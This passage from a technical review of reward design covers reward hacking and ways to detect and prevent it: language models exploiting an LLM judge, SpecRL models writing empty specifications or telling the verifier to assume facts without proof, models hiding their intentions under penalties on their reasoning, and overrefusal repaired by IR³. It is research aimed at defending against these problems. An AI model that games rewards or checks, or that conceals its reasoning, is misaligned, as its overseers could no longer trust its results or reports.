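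Fu and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters using several versions of the reward. A different language model then compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model. The table gives the length-adjusted win rates after one pass through the training data.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its average | 0.0% |
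| Score rescaled between its lowest and highest values so far | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Training on the raw score ruined the model while the judge's score kept rising. Clipping may have failed because its limits depend on the average score, so they rise as the model exploits the judge. A fixed ceiling reduced reward hacking in a separate test. Simple rescaling performed nearly as well as PAR, so the exact curve may matter less than preventing extreme scores from dominating.

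Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best model reached during training. It mainly keeps the model good for longer, so the choice of when to stop matters less. The benefit was also smaller with GRPO, which has no critic for large rewards to destabilise. One of the four models they tested did not collapse even with the raw score.

### Closing a loophole in an automatic check

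A formal specification states what a program does, and a verifier can prove that the program meets it. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) trained models to write specifications for existing programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Verification alone is a poor reward because every program meets a specification with no requirements.

Their reward has four stages, and an answer that fails one stage gets nothing from the later ones.

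1. 0.05 if the program can extract code from the answer
2. 0.15 if the code compiles
3. 0.30 if the verifier accepts it
4. Up to 0.50 for rejecting outputs that the program could never produce.

In the last stage, the researchers ran each program on real inputs and altered the outputs. A program that finds the largest number in the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 returns 5, so a good specification should reject 100. A specification that requires only a result at least as large as every element would accept 100.

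An empty specification would still earn 0.50 from the first three stages, while a serious attempt that compiles but fails verification earns 0.20. The model could therefore get stuck writing empty specifications. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues give zero to trivially true specifications. They also give zero to any answer that alters the program or tells the verifier to assume something without proof.

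The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, was tested on programs from a source not used in training. The share of its specifications that passed verification on the first attempt rose from 5.4 to 10.4 per cent, and the share of impossible outputs it rejected rose from 18.2 to 24.3 per cent. When the fourth stage was replaced with a yes-or-no comparison against a reference specification, these shares were 7.8 and 17.6 per cent, respectively.

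The researchers also trained a smaller model without the verification stage. Its specifications rejected more impossible outputs (29.4 per cent instead of 22.2), but fewer of the specifications passed verification than before reinforcement learning. The tests contain only wrong outputs, so a specification that rejects everything passes them all. The verifier prevents this by requiring the specification to accept the program's actual behaviour.

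These results support the test term and the verification stage, but they do not isolate the effect of the zero-reward rules for cheating. Those rules work only if the program detects the cheating. A nearly empty specification that the filter misses still earns 0.50 without rejecting any wrong outputs, which is more than the serious attempt that fails verification earns.

### Subtracting the part that rewards exploits

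*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) repairs a model after training in four steps, without access to the judge that trained it.

1. Train a network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set that also contains four answers by the earlier model. The network's score serves as a reconstruction of the reward.
2. Split the score into contributions from many separate features, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each input with a few active features.
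3. Find the features that raise the score unusually far, by more than two standard deviations, on known examples of reward hacking.
4. Train the model further on C − ηH, where H is the part of the score from those features, C is the rest and η sets the strength of the penalty.

The full reconstructed score is C + H, so using C − ηH is the same as subtracting (1 + η)H from the full score. H is the kind of correction term that preference learning is used to find, but it comes from labelled examples of bad answers instead of comparisons between pairs. For answers that were too long, the method found 22 suspect features, including ones for restating the question, needless caveats and padding with lists.

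In a synthetic test with a known true reward, penalising H reduced the gap between proxy and true reward from 1.86 to 0.41, while ignoring H reduced it only to 0.62. In a model that refused too many requests, subtraction cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent. Refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the method had not simply made the model more compliant.

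Beigi and colleagues needed 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking to find the suspect features, and a designer who has not yet noticed an exploit cannot supply those examples. The method also repairs a model only after the original training has used its computing budget.

### More terms and more loopholes

Yang and colleagues conclude that every extra shaping component "introduces a new surface that the policy can potentially exploit". They consider sparse rewards harder to hack because there are fewer ways to earn them. DIVER's unrestricted bonus clearly supports their view, since the model learned to earn it in a way that made its answers worse.

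A reward with fewer terms is not necessarily safer. SpecRL's verifier is simple and exact, but it accepts an empty specification, and adding a term made that loophole less attractive. It is more useful for a designer to ask how much reward an added term can give a wrong answer than to count the terms. Giving the bonus only to correct answers reduces this amount to zero, and a small bounded term keeps it below the reward for a correct answer. Neither helps if the main check is faulty, because a wrong answer that passes the check also receives the bonus.

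Wang and colleagues call penalising exploits one at a time unsustainable because new ones keep appearing. Their criticism applies to SpecRL's list of forbidden tricks and IR³'s labelled examples, but less to a limit on the judge's score, which requires no description of the exploit. Penalties can also teach a model to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave. Yang and colleagues cite research in which strong penalties on a model's written reasoning had this effect.

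Published results may also make auxiliary terms look more effective than they are, because researchers seldom publish the ones that failed. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) is an exception. It tested several ways of dividing reasoning into steps and scoring them, including a language-model judge, rule-based matching and measures of uncertainty. None helped with any of three model sizes on either of two datasets. Even when step rewards looked plausible, those that suited linear algebra differed substantially from those that suited logical inference.

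## Testing and revising the new reward

A rising training score cannot show that an added term works, because the score includes that term. Five tests cover most of the faults described so far: keeping separate records, scripting some bad behaviours, training for longer and in other ways, changing the environment, and finally removing the term.

### Keeping three records

Throughout training, the program should log the return from the original reward, the return from the added term, and a measure of success that is not used to calculate either. In the six-cell row, success means reaching cell 5. The table shows what would be logged for the best policy with no added term, with a penalty of 0.25 for each cell of distance, and with a one-sided bonus of 1 for each step towards the goal.

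| Added term | Original reward | Added term's return | Total | Reaches cell 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.26 | 0 | 5.26 | no |
| Distance charge | 3.19 | −1.40 | 1.78 | yes |
| Progress bonus | 5.26 | 5.74 | 11.00 | no |

The successful repair has the lowest total and the lowest original return, and only the last column shows that it worked. If the total rises but success does not, the term has failed, and the other columns show which part of the reward the agent is collecting.

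Knox and colleagues recommend reporting the true and shaped returns separately. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes BIRD, a benchmark for rewards written by language models. BIRD pauses training at up to 20 points and logs the return on the new reward and the return on the task's standard reward, along with a separate benchmark score.

The measure of success should not share sensors or code with the reward. If Popov and colleagues had judged grasping from the same wrong reference point that their reward used, a flipped brick would have counted as a success.

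### Scripting behaviours that ought to score badly

The designer can test the finished reward code by scripting unwanted behaviours and checking how much reward each one earns. Unlike a hand calculation, this also catches programming errors. For a distance term, useful behaviours to script include stopping just short of the goal, circling it, stepping back and forth, and ending the episode at once. The term fails if any of them earns nearly as much reward as the intended behaviour.

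The BIRD researchers tried this on two HumanoidBench tasks, walking and crawling, which use a simulated humanoid robot. One script made the robot hop along facing backwards, and another made it rock in place. Both earned at least 75 per cent of the reference reward, which is the reward supplied with the tasks.

A script is informative only if the reward might plausibly favor its behavior. During development, the researchers also checked whether each new reward gave an expert's run a higher return than a random policy's. The check rejected none of about 600 rewards, so they dropped it. CARD, one of the methods in the benchmark, instead compares successful runs with failed attempts from earlier rounds, which are closer than random behavior to what the next agent might learn.

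### Training longer, with other seeds and other algorithms

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. If the agent succeeds with only some seeds, it may be getting stuck in a local optimum with the others. If success rises and then falls while total reward keeps rising, the agent has probably found a loophole in the reward.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) trained agents with five seeds for each reward they evaluated. They took five policies saved near the end of each training run and tested each in five episodes. A designer should treat the resulting 125 episodes per reward as five results, because chance differences between training runs tend to affect all the policies saved from a run.

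Each policy used to test the new reward should be trained from scratch. In a maze experiment in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), two learned rewards looked sound because the policies trained alongside them had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as those of policies trained on the true reward. But new policies trained on the finished rewards had returns of −27 and −31.

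A reward can also work with one algorithm and fail with another, which Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) call overfitting in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Designing rewards by trial and error can lead to this problem, and 92 per cent of the 24 practitioners they surveyed had designed their latest reward that way.

The test task is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

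Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. They then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the order stayed the same, and 0 would mean the two orders were unrelated. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. A new discount factor can change which policy is best, as it did in the six-cell row. The learning rate has no effect on which policy is best, so the second result reflects only differences in how the agents learned.

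Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Across four algorithms and 107 rewards, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one reward, agents trained with DDQN stayed fed for an average of 46 steps per training episode, while those trained with A2C stayed fed for almost none. In 30 further runs, the gap was smaller, at about 28 steps for DDQN and 3 for A2C.

### How practitioners design rewards

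Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people experienced in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, work on this task for an hour. Each chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings.

| What the participants did | Share |
|---|---|
| Shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn without shaping | 97% |
| Judged how good each state was in isolation | 83% |
| Submitted a reward that was wrong for at least one layout of the grid | 53% |
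| Passed over a reward of their own that did much better with a standard algorithm | 68% (15 of 22) |

The researchers tested every reward with their own algorithms and settings, so the last figure measures how poorly the chosen rewards transfer. A participant may still have picked the best reward for their own setup. One participant tried a reward that kept a DDQN agent fed for about 28 steps per episode, then submitted one that kept it fed for 0.2 steps.

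Judging states in isolation caused most of the wrong rewards. One participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, being hungry and thirsty was worst, and quenching thirst mattered more than eating. The resulting reward gave 0.3 for every step on which the agent was hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever. As in the six-cell loop, each number looked reasonable, but the participant had not added them up over an episode. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

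Booth and colleagues advise defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help the algorithm learn. The designer can then tune the second version freely and judge the result by the first. Their evidence comes from a single small task whose true score was known. A designer with a misspecified reward has no such score and must first build an independent measure of success.

### Changing the environment

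An agent's good behaviour in one environment tests only part of its reward. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent chooses A, and nobody notices the mistake until A is unavailable and the agent chooses C over B.

In the food and water task, 83 per cent of the submitted rewards were right when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47 per cent were right when they were in opposite corners. One participant's reward gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty and 1 for being neither. Under this reward, leaving the water to eat was worthwhile when the food was near, but when the two were in opposite corners, the best policy was to stay by the water and remain hungry.

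A designer should therefore vary distances, obstacles, starting points and the amount of randomness. Adding cells to the six-cell row, for example, eventually leaves no distance weight that works. The designer should also retrain the agent in each new environment, because an old policy can fail there even when the reward is sound. Gleave and colleagues moved the wall in their second maze, and policies trained in the first maze ran into it. New policies trained in the second maze on two of the learned rewards did about as well as those trained on the true reward.

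### Removing the term

The last test is to retrain without the added term. If the term was meant to speed up learning, the agent should learn more slowly without it, or not at all. If the agent learns just as well, the term adds possible loopholes for no benefit, and the designer should leave it out. Nearly all the participants in the food and water study could have dropped their shaping after this test.

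If the term was meant to repair the reward, the original fault should return when the agent is trained without it. If the fault does not return, something else probably fixed it, such as longer training. Osei's cleaning robot needed this comparison because the penalty was added together with demonstrations and extra episodes.

The designer has usually tuned the learning rate and other settings with the reward term in place, so a fair comparison requires tuning them again without it. Booth and colleagues warn of the reverse case, in which removing part of an algorithm hurts performance only because someone tuned the reward to the complete version.

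### Comparing the reward's ranking with a person's

Five tests on every candidate reward would take a lot of training. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, can weed out poor candidates without any. A person ranks a set of recorded runs, the designer calculates each run's return, and the coefficient measures how well the two orders agree:

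(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs in the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for full agreement.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate it with four driving behaviours. One of them is a mixture of many trips rather than a single run.

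| Behaviour | Return | Reward's rank | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Safe trip 90% of the time, crash 10% | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four behaviours make six pairs. The reward orders five of them correctly and reverses one, ranking a one-in-ten chance of a crash above staying parked, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

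The designer ranked four behaviours in the six-cell row by hand. The faulty reward reverses three pairs in that ranking and scores 0. Adding the distance penalty of 0.25 raises the score to 0.67, the same as the driving reward's. Here, though, the only reversal is between stepping into cell 0 and shuttling forever. It is harmless because both behaviours are failures, but the coefficient counts it the same as a dangerous reversal.

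The coefficient can also be fairly high when the policy that maximizes the reward is the wrong one. Suppose a person ranks 12 runs and puts a loophole last, while the reward puts it first and orders the other 11 the same way. Only 11 of the 66 pairs are reversed, so the coefficient is again 0.67. A designer should therefore read the list of reversed pairs, starting with any in which the reward ranks a bad run above the best one.

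Potential-based shaping does not affect the coefficient if the runs in each pair start from the same state, because it shifts both returns equally. If the starting states differ, shaping can change which run has the higher return, which would make a harmless term look like a fault.

### Whether the coefficient helps designers

In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for the food and water task. When they saw only the rewards, they picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time. This rose to 93 per cent when they also saw the coefficients, and to 95 per cent with a chart of the rankings. They also reported a lower mental workload. The "expert" ranking of 12 runs came from the task's true score, so the study did not test what happens when a person ranks badly.

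The 2026 study used a harder problem. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers had watched pairs of landings and chosen the better landing in each pair. All participants could see the returns of both landings in a pair, but only six also saw the coefficient.

Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The reported spread implies that one of the five designed a reward that worked nearly every time and the other four designed rewards that almost never did, so a second reward that worked as well would have doubled that group's average.

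Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it, so Muslimani and colleagues automated the tuning. They replaced the count of agreements with a smooth function of the difference in returns, so that a program can adjust the reward to raise the score directly. The function levels off for large differences, which limits the influence of a mistaken judgement. In Lunar Lander, agents trained on these learned rewards landed successfully in 70 per cent of attempts, compared with 50 per cent for rewards learned with the usual Bradley–Terry training and 100 per cent for the game's own reward. The difference between the two kinds of learned reward could be due to chance.

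### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The coefficient depends on which runs the person ranks. Gleave and colleagues' EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) method compares two rewards move by move and ignores any difference due to potential-based shaping.

1. Replace each reward R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, b, y) − R(s, b, y) − γR(x, b, y)], where E averages over random states x and y and a random action b.
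2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

The adjustment removes shaping because its averages contain the same potentials with opposite signs. If the designer added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the term γR(s′, b, y) subtracts γΦ(s′), and −R(s, b, y) adds Φ(s). The leftover averages also cancel. The second stage uses a correlation, so multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the distance either. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

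A designer can measure the distance between the rewards before and after adding a term, but not the distance to an intended reward that nobody has written down. A term meant to be potential-based should give a distance of zero, and any other result points to an error such as a missing γ. If the term was meant to repair the reward, a distance of zero means that it has changed nothing that matters. However, the theory assumes that episodes never end, so the distance stays at zero even if the designer forgets to set the final state's potential to zero, a mistake that Grześ showed can change the best policy.

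EPIC can also detect differences between rewards that training would not reveal. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards for a small grid that have the same best policy when every move works as intended, and found an EPIC distance of 0.27 between them. If the agent sometimes slips, one reward favours a detour away from a cliff while the other does not.

The measured distance between two rewards depends on which moves are sampled. To show this, the researchers copied the true reward for their maze but gave a larger reward near one remote spot than at the goal. The distance between this reward and the true one was 0.00005 on moves by an expert, who never went near that spot, 0.017 on random moves, and 0.40 on a mixture of the two. Agents trained on the altered reward did as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward.

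The exact calculation is also harder in larger tasks because it needs the reward for every possible move. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that some shaping remains when moves are missing. The averages also include impossible jumps between random states, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward may give meaningless values for moves unlike those in its training data.

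### When language models write and revise the reward

Language models can now do much of the trial and error. A model reads a description of the task and writes several rewards as code. A program trains an agent on each and reports the results, and the model revises the best reward. BIRD, published in October 2026, compares such methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, and most methods trained 40 policies per search, eight in each of five rounds.

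*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six published methods and finds them surprisingly similar. One called REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks. The researchers also switched 30 design choices on and off across nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the saved policy that scored highest on its own reward
- giving the model a summary of the results
- using task success to rank the rewards
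- showing the model the last four turns of its work.

Most of the additions that seemed sensible, including several of the researchers' own, had no clear effect. They then combined a few simple choices into two new methods, which ranked first and second overall, and checked that this ranking held when they excluded every task used during development. A designer who revises a reward repeatedly should likewise keep some scripts and layouts unused until the end, because the revised reward may otherwise work on little besides the tests used to develop it.

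Later rounds of revision brought smaller gains. The researchers suggest this is because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the model mainly adjusted the weights. Changing the weights cannot correct a term that measures the wrong thing.

Revision also did not bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's reference rewards. Over five rounds on ten robot-arm tasks, the EPIC distance to the reference reward fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. The distance was also almost uncorrelated with the agents' performance. Because the reference rewards are shaped, a different reward may be just as good, so closeness to a reference reward is a poor reason to accept a new term.

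Two of the authors watched 257 clips of trained agents to find out what high scores meant. They rated how fully each agent completed its task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour looked. Of the 67 policies learned on HumanoidBench, 9 earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. The robots flailed wildly instead of walking or crawling.

The ratings come from two people who helped write the paper, so they are weak evidence for fine distinctions. The raters did not know which method had produced a clip, but they knew the purpose of the study, and across all tasks they agreed less about naturalness than about completion. On HumanoidBench, though, the result was clear, since 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. The scripted hopping and rocking support the same conclusion and do not depend on anyone's judgment.

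Videos don't show force, so the designer has to log it. In a task where a robot scratches a patient's itch, one policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the simulated arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Using a model to judge the clips adds another weakness, because a search that relies on it gets the least accurate ratings for its best policies. For those policies, the model's ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for human raters.

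### A checklist for the distance term

| Check | Accept the term if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Separate records | Independent success rises along with the total | Find the part that the agent is collecting, and change or remove it |
| Scripts | Every bad behaviour scores clearly below the intended one | Recalculate the weight, or change what the distance measures |
| Training | Success survives new seeds, longer runs and a second algorithm | Look for a local optimum or a loophole before tuning further |
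| Environment | Retrained agents succeed in layouts not used during design | Correct the reward for the layout that failed, then repeat every check |
| Removal | Learning slows down, or the fault that the term was meant to repair returns | Leave the term out |
| Human review | People who did not design the reward approve of the highest-scoring runs | Add what they object to as a new script, and revise |
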